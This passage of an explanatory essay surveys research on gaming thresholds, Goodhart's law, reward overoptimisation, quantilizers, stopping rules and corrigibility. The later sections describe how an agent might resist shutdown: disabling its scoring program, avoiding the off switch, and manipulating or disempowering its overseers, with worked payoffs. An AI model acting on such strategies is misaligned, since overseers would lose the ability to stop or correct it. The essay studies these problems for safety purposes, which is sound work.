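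*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2018) proved that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. It defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that a qualified case must incur to be accepted. As the threshold rises above the level that would be best without gaming, accuracy improves up to a point and then declines, while the burden never falls. A designer who cares about both should therefore set the threshold below the most accurate level. The paper also suggests raising the threshold gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a rule.

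The burden can fall unevenly. If gaining a point takes one group twice as much effort as another, its burden is twice as large, and the absolute gap grows as the threshold rises. In a sample of about 300,000 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under a simple assumption about the effort each point takes, every increase in the lending threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. With AI agents, the burden would probably fall on users whose legitimate work looks dangerous, such as an administrator who deletes whole directories every day.

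### Random thresholds

Hardt and colleagues point out that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, so secrecy is not a dependable alternative to raising the threshold. Braverman and Garg analyse a published rule that is partly random. In the example with values from 1 to 100, the designer could accept a case at 49 with probability 1/3, a case at 50 with probability 2/3, and every case from 51 up. Moving up one point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most 1/3, which equals the cost of the move, so nobody gains by moving.

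The random rule makes mistakes, but its total loss is lower than that of either cutoff. Here, loss is the expected number of wrong decisions plus the burden on qualified cases, assuming one case at each value. With a cutoff of 50, the loss is 2, because two unqualified cases are accepted. With a cutoff of 52, the loss is 1, all of which falls on the qualified cases at 50 and 51. With the random rule, the loss is 2/3, because there is a one in three chance of error at both 49 and 50.

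A designer who can randomise never does worse than one who can't, because a fixed rule is a random rule that always picks the same option. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested how much randomising can help on data about houses, consumer credit and card fraud. They drew one of two decision trees at random for each case. The simulated agents knew both trees but not which one would apply. With the difficulty of gaming chosen to show the largest difference, accuracy was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best single tree. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very hard or very easy. It came mostly from agents for whom satisfying both trees took too much effort, and satisfying one was not worth the effort for an even chance of acceptance. Using more than two trees added little.

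Geary and Gouk also compared randomisation with a fixed rule that the designer hides. The hidden rule often did better at first. On the card-fraud data, the agents identified the rule after pooling about 100 observed decisions, and its accuracy fell below that of the random mixture. AI agents could pool observations in a similar way, because thousands of copies of a model can run against the same limit and a developer may train the next version on all of their records.

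The main difficulty with a random rule is sticking to it. Once nobody games the rule, the values are accurate again, and the designer could make fewer mistakes by going back to a sharp cutoff of 50. Agents who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg proved, for their one-dimensional model, that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule is unstable in this way. They also note that the law may require equal treatment of identical applicants. A designer of agents would also need to make each draw final, because an agent that could resubmit the same action would eventually get a favourable draw.

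Random permission also seems poorly suited to irreversible actions. Few owners would accept a rule that discourages padding by sometimes allowing file deletions judged to be unsafe. Random audits avoid this objection because they add checks without permitting anything the basic rule would stop.

### Audits

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) argues that earlier models gave the designer too few tools. A designer who can only set the rule has to give less weight to any feature that is informative but easy to fake. If the designer can also check claims, the risk of being caught helps deter faking.

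In the paper's example, an applicant can earn acceptance honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Faking therefore saves 0.4, called the rent. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than acceptance would. If an audit detects the fake 5% of the time, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant takes the honest route. Faking stops when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught is at least the rent, which here requires a detection rate of at least 20%.

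More auditing can reduce welfare in this model. Some agents have little to lose when caught, and a single audit rate high enough to deter them may not be worthwhile, so the best rate can leave some gaming in place. Auditing also leads to some false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that welfare rises with the intensity of auditing up to the level that just deters gaming, then falls. Frequent detection with a mild penalty deters as well as rare detection with a severe one, but the two affect honest cases differently. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks and mild penalties.

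In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about penalties. They study claims for benefits such as Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with countable assets below $2,000. The more a claim pays, the more often the agency has to audit it. If a false claim pays 10 and the penalty is 50, an audit rate of 16% reduces the claim's expected value to 2. A claim that pays 20 needs a rate of 36% for the same result. In their model, harsher penalties and cheaper audits can only help.

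The two papers disagree about penalties because audits in Das and colleagues' model never mistake an honest claim for a false one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that audits can make this mistake, which seems closer to the case of AI agents. When dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good classifier stops are safe, so a developer who penalised every stopped action would mainly be penalising harmless work.

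Audits are also hard to allocate when agents have several ways around a rule. Auditing one route does little if an agent can switch to another, so the designer has to choose which combination of routes to cover. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this problem is NP-hard when the inspection budget is fixed, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. An efficient method exists if the designer has no fixed budget, can buy as many inspections as are worth their price, and cares only about deterrence.

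Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure in 12 rounds to an auditor who checks only some rounds. When the firm knew which rounds would be checked, it could report honestly in those and inflate the figure by 0.05 in the others without being detected. Choosing the rounds at random helped only if the auditor kept the choice secret. This is consistent with Geary and Gouk's result, since in both cases the designer can publish the probabilities but must keep the outcome of the draw secret.

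Burnat and Davidson found a second weakness in the auditor's allowance for statistical noise. For a reported rate of 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and about 10 with a sample of 100. An inflation of 5 points therefore exceeds the margin in the large sample but not in the small one. Requiring a minimum sample size fixes this problem but doesn't address unaudited rounds.

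A penalty deters an AI agent only if it affects what the agent does. A developer can make it do so by subtracting it from the reward during training. After training, audits still find bad deletions, but they may not make them rarer unless the agent considers the chance of being caught.

### How large the errors can get

In the example with 1,000 actions, the errors were assumed to be normally distributed, so they were almost never very large. Heavy-tailed errors are usually modest but occasionally enormous, and this difference matters a great deal when selection is strong.

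*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and examines G among the cases with the highest M. When G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, selecting more strictly on M keeps improving G. The correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but very slowly.

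If the goal has a maximum and the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier, the goal improves and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection neither helps nor does harm. If the error follows a power law, whose tail is heavier still, the goal improves at first and then falls back to its level without selection, which they call the strong form.

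The fall happens because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, the cutoff on M is 10, and the chance of an error near x falls off as 1/x⁴. A case then needs an error of at least 9 to pass. With power-law errors, cases that need a larger error to pass also overshoot the cutoff by more on average, so the passing cases with the lowest goal values have the highest average scores. The average score is 15 for passing cases with a goal of 0 and 14.5 for those with a goal of 1.

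A proxy can perform very well in ordinary testing and still have this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors are heavy-tailed, a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal justifies selecting about the top 14% of cases, but no smaller a share. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. When errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until selection narrows to about 1 case in 50 billion, according to their approximate formula.

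They also simulated 100,000 versions of a content recommendation system and ranked them by a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version with the highest measured value, about 61,000, had a true value of only 986. The best version had a true value of about 56,500.

These theorems assume that the size of the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption, the goal can become infinitely bad even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. This happens when the error's tail is heaviest in the worst cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined two kinds of dependence in detail. When the goal and the error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising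 with the proxy, and dependence changes only how fast it rises. In this case, which they call benign, the correlation among the selected cases still goes to zero.

In their second case, large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum of zero. The decline is faster when the error has lighter tails. The average value of the goal among cases with M above m falls roughly as 1/m² in one version and as 1/m³ in another with a lighter tail. It therefore matters whether a score's largest errors fall on the most harmful actions, even when its errors have fairly light tails.

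These results all concern selection for a high proxy. The clean-up agent selects for pay, and the proxy only determines which actions it may take, so normal errors don't protect the owner in the same way. The limit is still useful with normal errors, because the agent's median risk stays below about 71% of what it would be with no limit, however many actions it considers. Heavy-tailed errors remove even that protection. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a very heavy-tailed curve, with the same median size as before, the median risk of the best-paying of 1,000 permitted actions rises from 1.94 to about 2.6, compared with 3.20 with no limit. As the number of actions grows, the limit gradually stops making any difference.

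### Why the law is conditional

Many proxies remain useful under moderate optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training that rewards a language model for high scores but penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. It proves that if the errors in the reward have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets true usefulness rise without limit. If the tails are heavy, some models can get arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original. The actual reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails. In simulated training by Karwowski and colleagues, performance on the true goal fell in only a minority of runs.

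*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε for any available policy, the policy with the best proxy score falls at most 2ε short of the best policy on the true goal. At worst, the proxy overrates the chosen policy by ε and underrates the best one by ε. Similarly, if a risk score is never more than 0.5 below the true risk, no action that passes a cutoff of 0 has a true risk above 0.5, whether the agent considers ten actions or a billion. But the bound must hold for every action the agent could find. Small errors on tested cases don't establish this, because optimisation may lead to cases that nobody tested.

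Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They say some discrepancy is certain because training never satisfies its objective exactly and no objective captures everything developers want. A discrepancy stays harmless only under narrow conditions, they argue, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far to optimise such systems.

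Their case is stronger on the breaking point than on the default. The fact that a discrepancy exists is little evidence about its tails, and the tails that Kwa and colleagues measured were light, which is the less dangerous kind. But they measured only particular reward models at one time, and they warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. Designers can measure how a score's errors behave under the pressure their agents already exert, but those measurements don't bound the errors for an agent that searches ten times harder.

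## Theory: stopping optimisation before the proxy fails

If an agent does more harm the harder it searches, its designers can limit the search. In the earlier table, cutting the agent's choice from 100 permitted actions to 10 lowered its chance of harm from 92% to 23%, with no improvement to the risk score. Such a cap is still a threshold that somebody has to choose, though it applies to how hard the system optimises and not to any single action.

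### The overoptimisation curve

When a system optimises a proxy, its true performance often rises at first and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its scores, optimised language models against those proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

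They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model itself so that its answers score higher. In both cases they measured the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

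R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance. In best-of-n, the distance grows very slowly with n, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose all its gains by about step 2,700.

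Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models allowed more optimisation before the gold score peaked, but with a larger language model the score peaked at almost the same distance from the original behaviour as with a smaller one. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

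The peak can come very early. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through 476 training steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

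### Why performance turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically, for agents in small simulated worlds with a finite number of situations and actions. They describe each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. Using these frequencies as coordinates makes every policy a point, and together the possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners.

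A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. A policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is zero, they rank all policies identically.

In the simplest case, the polytope is flat and can be pictured as a fenced field. Suppose the proxy rewards going east and the true reward points north-east, so the angle between them is 45°. Each metre east adds 1 to the proxy reward and 0.71 to the true reward. When the agent reaches a fence, it can earn more proxy reward only by following the fence. If the fence runs 70° north or south of east, each metre along it adds 0.34 to the proxy reward, but the true reward rises by 0.91 if the fence runs north of east and falls by 0.42 if it runs south.

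The proxy is equally wrong in both fields, but only one field has a fence that turns the agent the wrong way. For the clean-up agent, a fence might be the point where it has deleted all the obvious junk and can free more space only by deleting files the owner may need.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the proxy has a magnitude of 1, as in the field, the agent stops when its proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. If θ is 45°, sin θ is 0.71, so the agent stops at the fence, where the gain drops to 0.34.

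The rule works because it allows for a true reward up to θ away on the far side of the proxy. The fence is 70° from the proxy, so if θ is 45°, the true reward could be up to 115° from the agent's path, and moving along a path more than 90° from a reward lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues proved that no true reward within θ of the proxy can fall before the stopping point. They also proved that stopping there gives the best worst-case result of any point on the path if the gain per unit of distance only declines along the path, as it does when the agent always takes the steepest route.

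The drawback is that the agent stops at both fences, because its designers don't know whether the true reward lies north or south of the proxy. If it lies north and the fence runs north, stopping gives up 0.91 of true reward per metre.

To see how often this matters, they generated random true rewards and proxies in four kinds of simulated world, including grids and trees. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, but that figure depends on how they drew the rewards and isn't an estimate of how often real agents fail. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of world. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

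The designers also have to choose θ. If they set it at 10°, sin θ is 0.17 and the agent continues along either fence. If the actual angle is 45°, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent may do as badly as one with no stopping rule. If they set θ too high, the agent gains less reward, but its reward never falls. Expert judgements of the agent's behaviour can help estimate the angle, but the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

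### When a limited agent does best

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how much information a proxy contains about what its designer wants. They compare an agent that optimises the proxy without limit to one that follows an uninformed policy, chosen without knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, so it achieves nothing but harms nobody.

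The unlimited agent's performance counts as catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a safety level that is no higher than the uninformed policy's average true reward. The proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to prevent this. Here p is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about the outcome that is easiest to achieve, averaged over the worlds it might face. D measures the gap between the safety level and the result of optimising an arbitrary reward.

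If the safety level is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary reward gives about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical phone photo contains. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive figure because they suggest that identifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of safe outcomes to choose from. Their conclusion depends on those estimates as much as on the theorem.

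The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, knowing that the owner would hate to lose their wedding photos doesn't help predict how they feel about their holiday photos. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value but still treats different groups of similar outcomes as unrelated. Real preferences are more structured than that, so the bound probably overstates how much a designer has to specify.

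Their other main result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns a limited agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts towards higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving far. However few bits the designer can provide, this agent beats every uninformed policy for some proxy and some amount of optimisation. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. When the assumptions of both theorems hold and the proxy has too few bits, the limited agent therefore also beats the unlimited one.

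This is a modest guarantee. The proof uses a proxy equal to a scaled-down true reward plus independent noise, and shows that true performance rises as soon as optimisation begins. It doesn't show where performance peaks or how high the peak is. Optimising a proxy with a systematic error, such as the score that treated large files as safe to delete, could reduce true performance from the first step.

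### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimisation by choosing at random among good options. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take. The agent ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

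The agent discards all actions outside that fraction, which makes the remaining actions more likely by a factor of at most 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution.

Suppose a careful assistant is equally likely to propose any of 10,000 clean-up plans, one of which destroys the only copy of the accounts, at a cost of $500. A randomly chosen plan has an expected loss of $0.05. An agent that always takes the top-ranked plan loses $500 if the proxy ranks the disastrous plan first. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the top 100 plans, so its expected loss is at most $5. With q = 10%, it picks from the top 1,000, and its expected loss is at most $0.50.

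The quantilizer's bound holds however wrong the proxy is, so heavy-tailed errors don't weaken it. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an estimate of the proxy's error, but a quantilizer only needs a trustworthy starting distribution.

The designer still has to choose q, and the best choice depends on how often the trusted plans do harm. Suppose the proxy scores follow a bell curve and one standard deviation of score is worth $1 to the owner, not counting the hidden harm. The average plan in the top 10% scores 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the average plan in the top 1% scores 2.67 above it. Going from 10% to 1% gains the owner $0.91 but raises the largest possible average loss from $0.50 to $5. Allowing for that loss, the best q is about 10% if one trusted plan in 10,000 destroys the accounts, about 57% if one in 1,000 does, and about 1.4% if one in 100,000 does.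 Choosing q therefore has the same calibration problem as setting a very high confidence threshold, because confirming a disaster rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 plans without a disaster.

*Embedded Agency* similarly warns that lowering the acceptable fraction, q, appears to improve performance until the method fails, possibly suddenly. A forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, points out that q also affects the chances of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A person's next plan is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Lowering q enough to make the chemistry solution likely also weakens the protection against a takeover.

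Long tasks weaken the bound too. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Ranking whole plans avoids this multiplication, but only if the agent can predict how each plan will turn out.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also requires a limit on the size of benefits the proxy doesn't measure. Without this limit, large unmeasured benefits in some trusted actions could offset severe harms in others, and a quantilizer might select only the harmful ones. If unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

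In tests on three simple control tasks and games, Carey's quantilizers all did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the proxy. But only one, with q = 1% on a task where a simulated robot had to hop, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Much of their advantage over the maximising agents may therefore have come from copying people.

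### Can designers find the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that designers can't know when to stop optimising because they have no formula for the true goal. Without one, they say, nobody can know how the gap between goal and proxy behaves in the tails of its distribution. No theorem in their paper proves this, and the theorems they cite about tails cover only particular distributions.

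An owner who has no formula for the true goal can still learn about the gap between it and the proxy. For example, an owner who couldn't define a tidy folder can still grade 200 finished ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, which uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate the n at which best-of-n gives the highest true quality.

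They also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the peak easy to find. The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose only answers with proxy scores between the 60th and 80th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th are good. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is then 0.8ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ, which is 32% at n = 3, 16% at n = 15 and 70% at n = 250. A designer who stopped at the first decline would miss the higher peak. Quality has at most one peak as n grows if it rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, but designers would have to check that condition.

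Designers can also watch for the decline as it happens. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system that ends a training run after k consecutive drops in a separate test of quality and keeps the best saved version. With k = 2, the system caught 99% of the failing runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. With k = 1, noise in the test could stop healthy runs. With k = 4, the system almost never stopped anything, because the failing runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and quality was tested only after every 15%, so few had time for four drops. The method therefore needs a well-chosen threshold of its own, and these results depend on a decline that the researchers built into the simulation.

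Another approach is to rely less on the highest scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-n on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew, while performance with a more pessimistic way of scoring answers kept improving. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer selection method on robot models, in which a higher score raised an action's chance of being selected but did not guarantee it. No single degree of softness was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

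The best defence of Maier and colleagues' claim is that all these methods need a trustworthy measure of the true goal, or of something very close to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted results at n = 60,000 because its gold scores came from a program that could grade any answer. The paper also cautions that the curves may stop holding once models can manipulate the proxy. A sample of 200 graded folders would probably include no disaster of a kind that happens once in 10,000 runs.

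The claim therefore seems wrong about average quality where grading takes little effort, but close to right about rare, severe harm. It also matters less during training, because developers can return to an earlier version of the model after they see a decline. A deployed agent can do damage that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of the accounts.

Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, but choosing a sensible margin requires some estimate of the point at which the proxy fails. A very cautious guess would reduce the risk but could also stop healthy runs. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, stopping every run of the vulnerable type halfway through caught all the failing runs, but it also cut short nearly two thirds of the healthy ones.

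## Theory: whether an agent has reason to accept being stopped

The theory so far assumes that an agent halts when its limit requires it to, but a capable agent may have ways to keep running. The clean-up agent, for example, might be able to turn off the program that scores its deletions. Whether it would gain by doing so depends on its goal and on how good the human reviewer's decisions would be.

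### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a person and a robot. The robot can act without oversight, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U.

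A person who always decides correctly allows the action if U is positive and blocks it otherwise, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

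Suppose the clean-up agent is about to empty the recycle bin. The bin has a 0.9 probability of holding only junk, in which case emptying it is worth 10 to the owner, and a 0.1 probability of holding something the owner needs, in which case emptying it is worth −50. Emptying it without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A perfect reviewer would block only the bad case, so deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent should therefore be willing to ask if asking reduces that value by no more than 5.

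If the reviewer catches only 20% of bad cases, the ones that get through cost 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 on average, and deferring is worth 5. That is only 1 more than acting, so the agent does better to act if asking costs more than 1. The original game has no cost of asking, but real questions take up someone's time. In general, if the reviewer catches a share r of bad cases and wrongly refuses a share f of good ones, and asking costs c, deferring beats acting by

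5r − 9f − c.

A reviewer who approves 95% of requests at random has r and f both equal to 0.05, which makes this value −0.2 even with no penalty for asking. Approval fatigue can therefore remove the agent's reason to ask, as well as let bad actions through.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more helpful kind of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, the person approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, the reviewer refuses 27% of the good cases but catches over 99% of the bad ones, and deferring is worth about 6.5. The formula doesn't fit a reviewer who has stopped reading, because that reviewer's decisions no longer depend on the size of the danger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and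 finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

### Agents that are too sure

The agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a bad case at 1%, even a perfect reviewer is worth only 0.5. If it is certain that the bin holds only junk, it gains nothing by asking, and any drawback to asking, including reviewer error, makes acting without asking better. This does little harm when the confidence is justified. But designers can't guard against unjustified confidence by making the agent doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with too little confidence achieves less for its user, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

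They also note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove an agent's reason to defer. In its example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is right, and the agent is supposed to learn it from the person's orders. But in 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever it learns, so it ignores even an order to shut down. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the other games can make up, since they contribute at most 1.9.

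Programming the agent to automatically obey shutdown orders raises the average result to 0.9. The person first orders the safe action, then shuts the agent down if it starts the risky one. But if the faulty version of the agent can find a route that avoids the shutdown button, it takes that route.

Carey notes that a wrong prior (the agent's initial beliefs) can cause the same problem. For example, if the clean-up agent starts with zero probability that the bin holds anything useful, no number of refusals can raise that probability, so it must treat every refusal as the reviewer's mistake. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. Spending caps enforced by separate software partly follow this recommendation, but the agent may still have reason to get around them.

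### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls an agent "settled" if it sees no benefit in human override, either as information about its goal or as a way of catching its mistakes. To a settled agent, override is only a risk. If finishing the folder is worth 10 to it, a 20% chance that someone will halt it and leave it with nothing lowers the expected value by 2. Reducing the chance of a halt is then useful for almost any goal that requires the agent to keep running.

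This agrees with the off-switch game. A settled agent is certain that its action is good, so its expected gain from deferring is −10f − c, which is never positive.

An agent with an incentive to avoid override may still do better by complying. Clark compares compliance with three alternatives: becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing their power. In an invented example, trying to influence the owner lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and has a 50% chance of reducing its expected loss from a possible halt by 1.5. It also has a 5% chance of provoking a certain halt, which would increase that loss by 8. The expected net gain is 0.75 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.25. If better detection raises the chance of provoking a halt to 10%, the agent loses 0.15 on average by trying, and compliance becomes the best choice.

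Clark also argues that a goal of promoting human welfare may not protect oversight. He estimates that roughly 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people oversee advanced AI. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare would count the harm of manipulating those few people as tiny, so a small gain elsewhere could outweigh it. The argument holds only if the goal simply adds up welfare and manipulating the overseers harms nobody else.

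The argument also depends on the agent being settled, because an agent that expects reviewers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them well informed, even if there are only a few of them. Clark conjectures that agents are settled by default but acknowledges that the evidence is contested. People correct a model's errors throughout much of its training, so it is at least as plausible that some agents learn to expect useful correction.

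### The cost of full obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that, in their model, obeying every order is best only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot that works out what the person wants from all their orders so far can do better by sometimes disobeying. For example, if the owner hurriedly tells the clean-up agent to delete everything more than five years old, a helpful agent would keep the deeds to the house.

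That advantage depends on an accurate model of the person. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more readily if the model includes irrelevant details. They therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience.

Their theorem treats all orders alike, but the argument for disobedience is much weaker for orders to stop, except when stopping is itself dangerous. Obeying a mistaken order to stop usually causes only a delay, while ignoring a correct one can lead to the loss of the only copy of the accounts.

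### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to being stopped. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to being destroyed. Thornley describes the aim as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

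A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this. If finishing the folder is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the agent gains by preventing a shutdown. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by causing one, perhaps by misbehaving until the owner intervenes. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, therefore studied a reward that adjusts to keep the two outcomes equal. The agent's utility is

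U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if someone does.

U_N is the value of the agent's normal work, U_S rewards a proper shutdown, and a is the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press the shutdown button. The adjustment f(a) is the expected value of U_N if no one presses the button minus the expected value of U_S if someone does.

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of the value of its normal work to change the chance of a press. An agent like this would have much less reason to game a stopping threshold, because it loses nothing by stopping.

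However, the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it writes a script to delete files overnight, and making the script obey stop commands would take one more second. The agent will skip that step no matter how heavily U_S penalises a runaway script, because f(a) cancels the penalty. Soares and colleagues think this flaw is hard to fix because it comes from the same balancing that makes the agent indifferent.

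Another flaw gives the agent a reason to have its bad runs stopped. Suppose a coin toss makes a run worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the expected value without a press rises to 10. The adjustment then makes the pressed runs worth 10 as well. A developer could create the same problem by giving every halted run the average reward of the completed ones, because the agent would then do best by getting its worst runs halted. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of calculating the expected values might fix this.

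Carey tested a simpler version, in which the agent is compensated only after it reaches a point where someone can shut it down. The agent avoided that point if doing so brought even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware.

### Learning without avoiding interruptions

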